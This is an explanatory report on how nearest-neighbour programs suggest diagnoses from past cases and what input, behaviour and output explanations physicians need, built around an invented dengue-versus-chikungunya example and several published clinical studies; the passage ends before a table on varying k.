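# Explanation methods for nearest-neighbour diagnostic suggestions in clinical decision support

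## How past cases produce a diagnostic suggestion

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, lists alerts, reminders, order sets, documentation templates and reference material alongside diagnostic support. This report is about diagnostic support, in which a program takes a patient's findings and suggests a disease that might account for them.

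A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could account for a patient's findings, and also the process of narrowing that list. For a patient with fever and a rash a week after a trip to the tropics, the list might include dengue, chikungunya, measles and a drug reaction. The physician uses the patient's history, an examination and tests to rule out diseases until one remains or treatment has to begin without certainty. One of the FDA's software examples is a program that analyses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and returns several candidate diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are highly improbable. The agency expects a clinician to review, revise and finalise the output.

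One of the oldest ways to build a program that suggests diagnoses is the nearest-neighbour method, usually written k-NN. The program keeps a file of past patients with recorded diagnoses, called the case base. It finds the k past patients most similar to the current one, called the neighbours, and uses their diagnoses to suggest one for the current patient.

In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) trace nearest-neighbour classification to the *Book of Optics*, where the scholar Alhazen used the idea in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise what they see. In his version, an object too unlike anything seen before got no label. Fix and Hodges gave the method its mathematical form in 1951, and in 1967 Cover and Hart proved that its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve. The proof assumes an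 unlimited supply of stored cases, so it does not guarantee that bound for a clinic with a few hundred.

Physicians have reason to find this procedure familiar, because they also learn from past cases, through case conferences, published reports and colleagues' recollections. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) surveys a branch of AI that took this habit as its model in the 1980s and 1990s. Case-based reasoning has four steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solution, revise it for the new problem, and retain the result for future use. Pradeep and colleagues argue that pointing to a past case justifies a decision much as a human expert would justify it. Plain k-NN retrieves similar cases and reuses them in the crudest way, by copying the neighbours' diagnosis. The physician has to revise that diagnosis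 for the new patient, and someone has to add the confirmed case to the file afterwards.

k-NN only partly resembles clinical reasoning. A physician who recalls an earlier patient can usually say why the resemblance seemed to matter, whereas k-NN calculates resemblance as a sum over whichever findings someone chose to code. A physician may therefore assume that a match has a clinical reason when it reflects only this calculation.

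### The procedure, on an invented example

A small example with six stored patients shows the arithmetic. The data are made up, so the patients' findings are not a guide to either disease.

The same mosquitoes carry dengue and chikungunya, two viral infections with overlapping symptoms. Suppose a clinic codes five findings as 1 (present) or 0 (absent), in this order: fever, rash, severe joint pain, low platelets (the blood cells that start clotting) and pain behind the eyes. Each patient's record is then a string of five digits. The case base holds three dengue cases, D1 to D3, and three chikungunya cases, C1 to C3. The physician enters 11101 for a new patient.

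| Case | Recorded diagnosis | Fever | Rash | Severe joint pain | Low platelets | Pain behind the eyes | Distance from the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| D1 | dengue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D2 | dengue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D3 | dengue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C1 | chikungunya | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | chikungunya | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
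| C3 | chikungunya | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first step, coding the findings, involves choices. "Severe" joint pain and "low" platelets each need a cut-off. The coding here leaves out the patient's age, the length of the fever and the travel history.

Next the program computes a distance between the new patient and every stored case. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, give the basic formula:

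$$d(q, x_i) = \sum_{f \in F} w_f \, \delta(q_f, x_{if})$$

Here $q$ is the new patient, $x_i$ is the $i$-th stored case, $F$ is the set of findings and $w_f$ is the weight of finding $f$. The term $\delta$ compares the two patients on one finding. For a yes/no finding, it is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. For a measured quantity, it is the size of the difference after the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, a platelet count in the hundreds of thousands would outweigh a temperature in degrees. If every weight is 1 and every finding is yes/no, the distance is the number of findings on which the two patients differ. D1 had low platelets and no severe joint pain, the reverse of the new patient on both, so its distance is 2. C3 agrees with the new patient on every finding, so its distance is 0.

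The program then takes the k closest cases. With k = 3, these are C3, C1 and C2. All three had chikungunya, so the vote is 3 to 0 and chikungunya comes first in the ranked list. Dengue may be listed below it with no votes or left out, depending on how the designers treat a disease that no neighbour had.

Chen and Shah describe the choice of k, here three, as a compromise between two kinds of error. If k is very small, one odd or misdiagnosed stored case can decide the answer. If k is large, the vote includes patients who have little in common with the current one. At the extreme, with k = 6 in the example, every stored case votes, so every patient gets the same 3 to 3 result whatever the physician enters.

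A simple count treats a neighbour at distance 0 and a neighbour at distance 2 alike. Designers who dislike this can weight each vote by closeness, and the usual rule that Cunningham and Delany give divides by the distance:

$$\text{Vote}(y_j) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d(q, x_c)^p} \, 1(y_j, y_c)$$

The last factor is 1 if neighbour $x_c$ has diagnosis $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. The exponent $p$ is normally 1, and a larger value further reduces the influence of distant neighbours. This formula fails in the example because C3 lies at distance 0, which means dividing by zero. Exact matches are not unusual with five yes/no findings, so a real program needs a rule for them. Another version replaces the fraction with $e^{-d}$, which equals 1 at distance 0 and decreases as distance grows. With k = 5, the neighbours are the three chikungunya cases plus D1 and D3, and a simple count gives 3 to 2. For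 the same five cases, exponential weights give about 1.74 for chikungunya and 0.27 for dengue, so the weighting alone widens the lead to more than six to one.

Ties in distance also need a rule. With k = 4, D1 and D3 are tied for fourth place at distance 2. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) defines the neighbourhood to include both, giving five neighbours and a vote of 3 to 2. Chen and Shah assign every stored case a random number and include the tied case with the lower number, giving four neighbours and a vote of 3 to 1. Such ties are routine because five yes/no findings with equal weights allow only six possible distances. Both rules are valid, but a physician looking at the list of neighbours cannot tell which one produced it. An even k can also produce a tied vote.

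### Three roles for similar cases

In the example, the prediction comes directly from the neighbours, and the method can't produce one without them. *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a real model of this kind, built from the records of 10,059 patients at a public clinic in Singapore. The patients had type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, abnormal blood lipids or a combination of these. The model estimates the risk that a patient will develop a complication of the eyes, feet, kidneys, heart or large blood vessels within five years. It predicts complications rather than diagnosing existing disease, but it follows the same steps as a diagnostic model.

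The program compares patients on 69 variables, including age, years with each disease, blood tests and drug doses. Fang and colleagues modified the standard method by changing how these variables are weighted. Three clinicians agreed on a weight for each variable, on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave years with each disease a 10, age and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) a 5 each, and the dose of any single drug a 1. Because the program multiplies each variable by its weight before squaring the differences, a difference in a variable weighted 10 adds a hundred times as much to the sum as the same difference in a variable weighted 1, rather than the ten times most people would expect. The program then finds the ten nearest patients and reports what happened to them. If four of the ten had a complication, the estimated risk is 40%.

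Fang and colleagues tested the model on 3,018 patients kept out of the case base. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who went on to have a complication than to one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nearest-neighbour model scored 0.718 with the clinicians' weights and 0.688 without them. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, scored 0.695, and two less transparent methods, a random forest and a support vector machine, scored 0.764 and 0.766. The paper describes these results as comparable, which is generous, since the confidence intervals of the two best models lie wholly above that of the nearest-neighbour model. On these 2021 figures, the nearest-neighbour model, whose predictions a doctor can trace to ten actual patients, scored about 0.05 lower than the two best models.

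In a mock consultation, the patient is 40 and has poorly controlled diabetes, and four of the ten neighbours (40%) had complications. To argue for insulin, the doctor opens the timeline of one neighbour who started insulin, brought the blood sugar under control and avoided complications. The doctor picked that neighbour for effect and could equally have opened the record of one who fared badly, whereas the 40% figure is based on all ten. That neighbour was also 59, nineteen years older than the patient, which no one would expect from the phrase "patients similar to yourself".

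Fang and colleagues suggest that models like theirs may need less scrutiny before use because they report what happened to similar patients and do not claim to predict what will happen to this one. This is hard to accept, because the doctor in the mock consultation uses the figure as a forecast, and validation checks whether the ten neighbours' outcomes are a good guide to the new patient's. Their other cautions are more convincing. The database needs regular updates, and the program should flag patients who are too unusual to have proper neighbours, as with Alhazen's reject option. Four years later, Pradeep and colleagues still name the upkeep of the case base, along with limited generalisation, as a problem that often holds case-based systems back.

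Similar cases can also explain another model's prediction. For example, a neural network returns "dengue", and a second program looks for past cases to show beside the answer. Pradeep and colleagues describe work on pairing a network with a case-based "twin" in this way. The second program may be a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the network, or it may search among embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each case. In both designs, the cases shown did not produce the diagnosis and may not reflect what did, so the explanation needs evidence of its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the model's answer.

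A program can also show similar cases without making a prediction. It would display the full records of C3, C1 and C2 and leave the diagnosis to the physician. Since there is no prediction for an explanation to be faithful to, the remaining question is whether the program selected sensible cases. The display is still not neutral, because three chikungunya records in a row amount to a suggestion.

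### Three questions a physician can ask

Suppose the physician in the example doubts the suggestion of chikungunya. Different doubts call for different information.

An input explanation tells the physician what was entered for the patient and which cases the system can draw on. Here, the input is the string 11101, and the case base holds three dengue and three chikungunya patients. The explanation would also say whether the 0 for low platelets means a normal count or a test that nobody has ordered. Such details matter in the Singapore model, where 2,175 of the 10,059 patients had no result for LDL cholesterol and Fang and colleagues filled the gap with a normal value of 3.0. Any two patients without the test therefore match perfectly on LDL cholesterol, even though neither has a result.

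A behaviour explanation describes how the system measures likeness and selects neighbours, so a physician can see why it chose these past patients and not others. In the example, the program counts differing findings, gives all five findings the same weight and keeps the closest three patients. C2, who had no fever, therefore ranks level with C1, who had fever but no pain behind the eyes. A physician who thinks fever should count for more disagrees with the program, but can discover this only by knowing the weights.

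An output explanation shows how the selected neighbours led to the suggested diagnosis. In this case, all three neighbours had chikungunya, and each had one vote. The nearest dengue cases differed from the patient in two findings, which made them too distant to be given a vote.

Cunningham and Delany divide the method into two stages, finding the neighbours and then using them to determine the class, and the boundary between behaviour and output follows this division. Showing the neighbours alone does not cover both stages. Chen and Shah see an advantage in letting practitioners use the neighbours to judge whether the distance suits the task, but their practitioner is building the model and can look for patterns across many wrong predictions. A physician has only one patient's prediction to examine and does not yet know whether it is wrong.

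The FDA asks for much the same information under different headings. Software of this kind can stay outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The agency therefore recommends that developers identify the required inputs and explain how to obtain them. It also recommends describing the method and the underlying data in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own, and flagging missing, corrupted or unexpected values in the output. The guidance is not binding, and it cites no trial in which such information led to better diagnoses. It groups the underlying data with the method and the missing values with the output. For a nearest-neighbour system, both fit better under input, because the program works from the stored cases as directly as from the patient's own record.

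## Explaining the input: the patient's record and the stored cases

In the invented example, the new patient's record had a 0 for low platelets. Suppose nobody had measured the platelets, so the physician left the box empty and the program stored it as "absent". The next morning the laboratory reports a low count, the physician changes the record from 11101 to 11111, and the program runs again. The table gives the distances for both records and for a comparison that leaves out platelets.

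| Case | Recorded diagnosis | Platelets stored as absent | Platelets left out | Platelets entered as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | dengue | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D2 | dengue | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D3 | dengue | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | chikungunya | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C2 | chikungunya | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C3 | chikungunya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vote with k = 3 | | chikungunya, 3 to 0 | depends on the tie rule | dengue, 2 to 1 |

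The suggestion changes from a unanimous chikungunya to dengue, although the case base and the method stay the same. One box can do this because, with equally weighted yes/no findings, changing one finding changes the distance to every stored case by exactly 1. The distance falls for cases that disagreed with the patient on that finding and rises for the rest, so the difference between two cases' distances can change by 2. C3 started 2 closer to the patient than D1, and the two ended at the same distance. If the finding had a weight of 5, the difference would change by 10.

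### Gaps in the patient's record

The column without platelets uses only the four findings the clinic had on the first day. C3 still matches perfectly, but D1, D3, C1 and C2 tie for the other two places. A program that admits all tied cases gets 3 to 2 for chikungunya. A program that breaks ties at random picks both dengue cases one time in six, and then suggests dengue. The four findings favoured chikungunya, but the vote was unanimous only because of the empty platelet field.

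Leaving out unknown findings is more accurate than storing them as absent, but it can make a nearly empty stored record look like a close match. A stored patient with only one recorded finding can differ from the new patient on at most one finding. Designers can correct for this by dividing the distance by the number of findings compared, though a stored patient who matches on the only finding compared still gets a distance of 0.

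Most displays would not have revealed the platelet problem. A summary reading "low platelets: absent" repeats the error. A list of neighbours is worse, because C1, C2 and C3 also have a 0 for low platelets, so the patient would appear to match them. A display can reveal the gap by using separate labels for "absent" and "not measured" and showing the value the program substituted: "Platelets: not measured. Value used: absent." The program could also run the case with both possible values and show the physician, before anyone is treated for chikungunya, that a low platelet count would change the suggestion to dengue.

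*Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of French clinicians at 29 trauma centres about predicting haemorrhagic shock, a circulatory failure caused by blood loss. Teams treating it often have to act before laboratory results arrive. Only 55 people responded, and 20 finished the questionnaire. Respondents saw a patient with a missing value and the predictions of three simple models, none of which used nearest neighbours. The researchers then offered the average haemoglobin of other patients to fill the gap. Almost all of the 23 who answered this part found it no help, and one wrote "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value". Another wanted software to mark every filled-in value and show its uncertainty, so that clinicians could compare the predictions with and without that value.

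The respondents did not agree on what to do instead. Many estimated the value from the patient's history and other findings. Some assumed the worst, which in the example would mean entering low platelets and getting a suggestion of dengue. Others left the score incomplete. If clinicians handle a missing value differently, a program that fills it in without telling them will use a value that some of them would not have chosen. The survey recorded preferences, so it does not show that a "not measured" label prevents wrong diagnoses.

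Trauma care also limits how much information a display can usefully show. According to a summary by CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA's position is that software for urgent decisions generally cannot meet the independent-review condition because clinicians lack the time for that review. A page of data-quality notes would not help a team treating a bleeding patient, but a single line about a missing value might.

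### Turning notes into codes

In the example, the physician ticks boxes, but many systems take findings from written notes. Faviez, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, reviewed work published between 2009 and 2019. Of the 61 studies on diagnosis after birth, 22 used findings that software had extracted from health records or case reports. The 17 studies that covered the whole range of rare or genetic diseases all used coded findings of this kind.

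Extraction can introduce errors that are not visible in a list of codes. For example, the note "no rash, sister has severe joint pain" mentions two findings but attributes neither to the patient. If the software codes both as 1, the physician sees two plausible symptoms.

A term can also match more than one entry in a medical vocabulary. *A Mobile App That Addresses Interpretability Challenges in Machine Learning–Based Diabetes Predictions* (Hendawi, Li and Roy, 2023) describes this problem in XAI4Diabetes, an app that predicts diabetes and explains the data behind its predictions. The app links each item in its data sets to a medical concept, choosing among the candidates by comparing embeddings of the words and using related items as context. A physician who taps on "alopecia" gets a definition (hair loss) and a link to an outside source. This helps with an unfamiliar term, but to check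 whether the software matched the term correctly, the physician needs to see the original words next to the code. The app's user survey did not test the matching.

Even a correct code leaves out detail. "Fever: 1" can mean either a mild fever on one evening or a week at 40 °C. Specialists in rare diseases objected to this kind of omission when they tried a German program that searches for similar patients.

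### What rare-disease specialists asked to see

DISERDIS is a prototype program from MIRACUM, a consortium of German university hospitals. A physician enters an undiagnosed patient, and the program compares that patient with diagnosed patients at eight hospitals. This search suits rare diseases, since one hospital may never have had a patient with the same disease.

In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for rare diseases*, Schaaf, Sedlmayr and colleagues (2021) tested the prototype in late 2019 with eight specialists, one from each hospital. The specialists thought aloud while they worked, in sessions of 18 to 43 minutes. They all worked on the same patient, a 49-year-old woman with neurological and lung symptoms, and the database held ten fictitious cases.

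The specialists asked for more information about both inputs. One found the symptom list adequate only for a first overview. "Fever" needed a temperature and a pattern over time, and "paraesthesia" (abnormal sensations such as tingling) needed a location. Most found the family history too thin, and some suggested a family tree. They had no use for dates of birth but wanted the age at diagnosis, and one asked for the age at which symptoms began.

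Two specialists wanted the doctors' letters, laboratory results or images behind a recorded diagnosis, partly to find out who had made it. Another proposed letting physicians mark a diagnosis as valid or invalid, for example according to whether it followed medical guidelines. All three were asking for provenance, meaning where a stored case came from and how it acquired its label.

The match itself confused the specialists most, because the program presented two patients as similar without showing which symptoms or diagnoses they shared. This gap in the behaviour explanation also weakens the input explanation, because a physician who can't see which entries produced the match doesn't know which ones to double-check.

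Before running a comparison, the user has to select which hospitals to search, and the specialists also took a long time to find the icon for this. Someone who overlooks such a setting could think "no similar patients" applies to all eight hospitals when the program had searched fewer.

Seven of the specialists filled in a standard usability questionnaire, and the prototype scored 73.21 out of 100, which counts as "good", although users complained that they couldn't follow its results. The test was small, and its ten invented cases could not reproduce the contradictions and gaps of real hospital records. The researchers also already knew the participants, and they did not measure whether the extra information would have improved diagnoses.

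### Who made the diagnosis, and how

The specialists had good reason to ask about the evidence behind a stored diagnosis, because k-NN copies the diagnosis. Faviez and colleagues note that a genetic test usually settles the diagnosis of a rare disease. A case base may well contain some patients diagnosed by such a test and others diagnosed by a physician from their symptoms, and a simple vote counts them equally.

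Suppose that in the example a virus test confirmed the diagnoses of D1 and D3, while a physician diagnosed C3 with chikungunya from symptoms alone, during an outbreak. With the corrected platelet count, all three are neighbours and each has one vote. C3's vote deserves less confidence because no test confirmed the diagnosis, and because the physician relied on joint pain and rash, which the program also uses to compare patients. Matching a patient to C3 therefore partly repeats the physician's reasoning and adds less independent evidence than matching one to D1.

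For each neighbour, a physician needs to know where and when the diagnosis was made, what confirmed it and whether anyone has revised it since. The display should also distinguish the hospital's own patients from cases in the medical literature. In one of the FDA's examples, software remains a regulated device if it bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A case base with no record of how its diagnoses were made would seem to have trouble meeting that standard.

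Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Personalized Medical Decision Support System Based on Explainable Machine Learning Algorithms*, went further and built provenance into the ranking of neighbours. Their breast cancer program uses about 1,200 cases from Maputo Central Hospital in Mozambique. After finding similar cases, it computes a source score for each one from three facts: the expertise of the physician it came from (weight 0.4), whether that physician was willing to be named (0.1), and how other physicians rated the quality of the case (0.5). Ten breast cancer doctors supplied the ratings from which the researchers derived these weights. The program then combines the similarity $S_t$ of case $t$ with its source score $P_t$:

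$$SP_t = \frac{2\,S_t\,P_t}{S_t + P_t}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two scores, so a case ranks high only if both its match and its source are good. In the paper's worked example, case 683 rises from fourth place to first and case 1135 drops from first to fourth. The published values imply source scores of 0.96 for case 683 and 0.72 for case 1135.

The paper lists the new patient's tumour as malignant. Case 1135 was benign, and so was case 683, which replaced it at the top. Case 683 had a more reputable source, but its diagnosis was still wrong for this patient. The program's reported accuracy of 99.40% was measured before the source scores are applied, so it does not measure their effect on the diagnosis.

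The evidence on adoption comes from ratings by ten breast cancer doctors, who scored the program with and without the source information. With it, "adoption of knowledge" rose from 75.56% to 91.11%, and "intention of continued use" rose from 48.89% to 90.56%. The paper labels these figures as the percentage of participants answering "yes", but they are average scores on a ten-point scale, converted to percentages. The study did not measure how often the doctors followed a suggestion or whether the suggestions they followed were correct, so the result shows only that they liked the version with source information better.

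Merging the two numbers also hides how much each contributes. A physician who sees 0.858 for case 683 can't tell that the similarity was only 0.776 and that the source raised the score. Showing the similarity and the source side by side would let the physician decide how much weight to give the source.

### Patients the case base lacks

The example's case base has no measles patients, so the system will suggest dengue or chikungunya for a patient with measles, whatever the physician enters. Adding one measles case would hardly help. With k = 3 and a simple count, a disease with one stored case gets at most one vote, so it can at best tie with two other diseases. An input explanation should therefore list how many stored cases each disease has, including zeros for missing diseases that a physician would want to consider.

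Zeros will be common for rare diseases. In the studies that Faviez and colleagues reviewed, the data sets for systems covering all rare diseases had a median of 161 real patients, while more than 7,000 rare diseases are known. Some of those systems can suggest a disease without a stored example because they compare patients with expert descriptions of diseases, but a nearest-neighbour program cannot.

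The patient groups covered and the age of the records matter in the same way. If the clinic in the example had collected its cases before chikungunya reached the region, the system would suggest dengue for every patient. A physician would become suspicious if the screen showed the date range of the cases, but not if it showed only their total number.

Hendawi and colleagues' app, XAI4Diabetes, explains to physicians its data, its model and its prediction, in that order. The data explanation gives the source, size and contents of the data sets. The app's models are a neural network, a random forest and a decision tree. Ten physicians tried it on four patient cases. All ten agreed, nine of them strongly, that the data explanation helped them understand what the model had learned from. Only six agreed that the app's explanation helped them understand how the model generates a prediction, and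 two disagreed. The researchers suspect that terms such as "hyperparameter" (a setting fixed before training) made the explanation harder to follow.

By physicians' own account, data seem easier to explain to them than algorithms. The survey did not cover whether the data suited their patients, which is the harder question. One of the two data sets describes 768 women of Pima heritage. The other comes from a diabetes hospital in Sylhet, where 320 of the 520 people had diabetes, a proportion that does not indicate how common the disease is elsewhere. All ten physicians found the predictions reasonable, so the study probably included no errors for them to catch.

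More recently, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) used the same kind of data with more people in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, through an online panel. The participants worked with a diabetes model trained on a data set from 1988 that contains only women and has many zeros. A zero is plausible for the number of pregnancies but not for a living patient's blood pressure, so this is the platelet problem again in a measured quantity. A dashboard showed a data-quality score, the distribution of each variable and the factors that mattered most to the model.

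Half the participants then edited the training data by hand, and the other half chose among automatic corrections. In the first group 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the second. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly within the ten minutes, so trial and error may partly explain these results. Trust did not change significantly in either group. In their comments, participants said that a high quality score made them more confident and a low one would make them rely on their own judgement, and one wanted to know where the data came from. Both groups had the same dashboard, so the study can't separate the effect of explaining the data from the effect of everything else on the screen. A single score is also too coarse for k-NN, because some of the three records that vote may be poor even if the case base is good on average.

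Some designers add artificial patients to groups that have few real ones. Hendawi and colleagues generated synthetic cases to balance the Pima data. In Bhattacharya and Verbert's *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), 35 healthcare experts guided the generation of data for under-represented groups and reduced the imbalance without loss of accuracy. In a nearest-neighbour program, though, a generated case could appear as a neighbour, so the display has to label such cases to keep physicians from mistaking them for real patients.

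These studies measured accuracy, trust and opinion. *The Data Hospital* (2026) outlines a more demanding evaluation for proposed software that would explain data-quality problems to researchers and data stewards. Evaluators would give users deliberately incorrect suggestions and record which ones they accept. The evaluation is still a plan, and the software is not intended for clinicians, but the design would suit a diagnostic program well.

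### Errors that complete records still contain

Suppose the laboratory swapped two samples, so D3 was recorded as dengue but was actually chikungunya. The entry for D3 would still be complete, with the hospital, the date and a positive virus test. With the corrected platelet count, D3 supplies one of the two votes for dengue, so the right label would have changed the result to 2 to 1 for chikungunya. The same kind of mix-up could affect the new patient's platelet count, and the display would still report it as measured.

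A program can search for suspicious labels by treating each stored case as a new patient. D3's nearest neighbours are C1, a chikungunya case, at distance 1, and D1 and C3, both at distance 2, so they would outvote its label by 2 to 1. The program could flag D3 for someone to check against the original laboratory report. But it would also flag a correctly diagnosed dengue patient with severe joint pain, so a clinic that deleted every flagged case would lose its examples of dengue that looks like chikungunya.

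## Explaining the model's behaviour: distance, weights and number of neighbours

With the low platelet count entered, the patient's record reads 11111 and the three neighbours are D1, D3 and C3, so dengue wins by 2 votes to 1. Each neighbour's record matches the patient's on four of the five findings. D1 had no severe joint pain, D3 had no pain behind the eyes, and C3 did not have low platelets. A physician who opens the three records can't tell whether the program treats these mismatches as equally serious.

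Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that researchers often oversimplify by calling k-NN self-explanatory because it can point to the stored cases behind an answer. A stored case with hundreds of features may be too much for anyone to take in, and looking at it does not show which features mattered. Even the 69 variables in the Singapore model are too many to compare by eye.

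SupportPrim PT, a program used by physiotherapists in Norway, finds past patients with similar muscle and joint pain and shows how they were treated. It suggests treatments, not diagnoses, but it retrieves patients in much the same way as a diagnostic system. *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (Klevanger, Bones and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2021 with ten physiotherapists and eleven patients who had used it. One physiotherapist asked, "What factors does the system use to find these similar patients?" The physiotherapist sometimes found the resemblance obvious, but at other times the patients seemed to have been entered at random.

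The physiotherapists blamed the poor matches on the small case base and avoided showing them to patients. They may have been right about the cause, but badly chosen weights can produce the same odd list of neighbours. The program also filters its results, showing only the most similar patients who recovered well. Anyone who takes these for the most similar patients overall will think such patients usually do well. An explanation of the model's behaviour should therefore mention any filter as well as the distance.

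### Splitting a distance into its parts

The distance in k-NN is a sum, so a program can show what each finding adds to it. The table lists the mismatches for every stored case, followed by the distances under three sets of weights. In each of the last two columns, one finding has a weight of 3 and the others keep a weight of 1.

| Case | Recorded diagnosis | Findings that differ from the patient's | All weights 1 | Low platelets 3 | Severe joint pain 3 |
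|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | dengue | joint pain | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D2 | dengue | rash, joint pain | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D3 | dengue | pain behind the eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | chikungunya | platelets, pain behind the eyes | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C2 | chikungunya | fever, platelets | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C3 | chikungunya | platelets | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vote with k = 3 | | | dengue, 2 to 1 | dengue, 3 to 0 | chikungunya, 2 to 1 |

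Tripling the weight of low platelets moves C3 from distance 1 to distance 3. D2 replaces it among the nearest neighbours, and the vote for dengue becomes unanimous. Tripling the weight of joint pain instead moves D1 to distance 3. C1 and C2 are tied to replace it, and chikungunya wins with either one. The patient, the case base and k are the same in all three columns, so the difference in diagnosis comes from the weights.

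The program could also report how far a weight has to move before the answer changes. If the other weights stay at 1, any weight above 2 for joint pain changes the answer to chikungunya, but dengue remains the answer at every platelet weight above zero. A physician who regards severe joint pain as the best clue to chikungunya would learn that the program's answer depends on a judgement they don't share.

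This kind of breakdown is faithful because it consists of the numbers the program added up, though for a distance between embeddings in a neural network, the parts have no clinical names. A list of weights alone can mislead, as in the Singapore model, where squaring exaggerates the gaps between the weights. A physician also needs to know how the program compares two values of the same finding.

SupportPrim shows how much can depend on that comparison. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, describe a score that measures likeness instead of distance:

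$$\text{Sim}(Q, C) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \text{sim}_i(q_i, c_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $Q$ is the new patient, $C$ is a stored patient and $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$. $\text{sim}_i$ runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a full match. Where possible, the researchers based it on the smallest difference that matters clinically. Pain ratings within 2 points of each other count as identical. For physical activity, five days a week fully matches six or seven, but the similarity between zero days and one day is only 0.4. A physiotherapist who saw only the raw values might expect the reverse, because five and seven differ by two days, while zero and one differ by only one.

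Granviken and colleagues work through an example with five of the program's 29 attributes. Mental distress has a weight of 8, the number of pain sites 2, and expectations of recovery, sleep and ability to work 4 each, so a perfect match earns 22 points. Patient A loses 1.6 points, all on mental distress, and scores 0.93. Patient B matches exactly on mental distress but loses 2.8 points on expectations, pain sites and sleep, and scores 0.87.

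The other two patients in the example score 0.73 and 0.62. The four patients would rank in the same order if all five weights were equal, so the weights don't change the ranking here. In the dengue example, they reverse the diagnosis. A physician can't tell from a single breakdown whether the weights changed the result. The program has to rank the cases again with other weights and report whether the answer changes.

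A breakdown also covers only the attributes in the formula. Klevanger and colleagues mention matches that looked reasonable but came with unsuitable treatments, including activity levels contraindicated for patients with chronic fatigue syndrome. If a formula ignores such a condition, two patients can match on every line of the breakdown and still need different care.

### Weights from experts and weights from data

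The developers of SupportPrim built three versions of the program: one with equal weights, one with weights derived from data and one with weights set by experts. They kept the expert version because they wanted to emphasise the published evidence on what predicts recovery. They adjusted the weights in rounds, using 14 patients who represented five types of complaint, so that the program would match each patient with someone of the same type. This left a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, because there were 29 of them and only 14 patients to check them against.

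The experts also raised the weights of attributes that matter for choosing a treatment. Mental distress got the highest weight, partly because it affects how well treatment works and partly because physiotherapy may be able to reduce it. A physiotherapist who disagrees with this weight would need to know both reasons. Granviken and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow a formal consensus method and that doing so could have led to different weights.

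A test of the program compared each of the 105 patients in the case base with the patient the program ranked as most similar. On a screening questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the two differed by 9.3 points on average. Two patients picked at random would differ by about 18 points on average, judging by the spread of the scores and assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With a larger case base of 486 patients, the average difference between matched patients fell to 8.2 points.

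So the program finds patients who resemble each other. However, the questionnaire also covers some of the program's attributes, such as pain and distress, and the paper describes the result as expected. The paper reports no such figures for the versions with equal or data-driven weights, so the test can't show that the experts' weights improved the matches. The Singapore study found a modest gain from its clinicians' weights but did not compare them with learned weights.

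A program can learn weights by treating each stored case in turn as a new patient and adjusting the weights until the nearest neighbours tend to share that case's diagnosis. In the example, all three dengue patients had low platelets and none of the chikungunya patients did. No other finding separates the two diseases perfectly, so a learning program would give platelets the most weight and suggest dengue for the new patient. If an expert instead tripled the weight of joint pain, the suggestion would be chikungunya.

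Six patients are far too few to justify the learned weight. If three of the six happen to have a finding that is unrelated to either disease, it will still separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten. Among 69 such findings, about seven on average would separate the groups perfectly by chance.

Larger case bases make such accidents rarer, but they don't remove bias caused by how clinics collect data. If doctors order platelet counts mainly for patients they already suspect of having dengue, and the program stores "low platelets" as absent when no count was taken, the feature partly records the doctors' suspicion. The program would then learn a large weight for it even if the blood test were useless.

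Chen and Shah point out that some learned distances are more complex than a list of weights. A random forest, for example, can be seen as a nearest-neighbour method that learns its own distance. Roughly, two patients are close if the forest's decision trees often sort them into the same group. A short table of weights can't describe such a distance, because the importance of one finding may depend on the others.

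For a plain weighted sum, the display can show where each weight came from, such as "severe joint pain: 3, set by two infectious-disease specialists" or "low platelets: 3, learned from six cases". A physician can question the specialists' reasons for the first weight, but the second has to be tested on patients the program has not seen.

### What happens when k changes

The number of neighbours is also a choice, and testing other values takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already calculated all the distances. The next table gives the results for the new patient when the program breaks ties at random.

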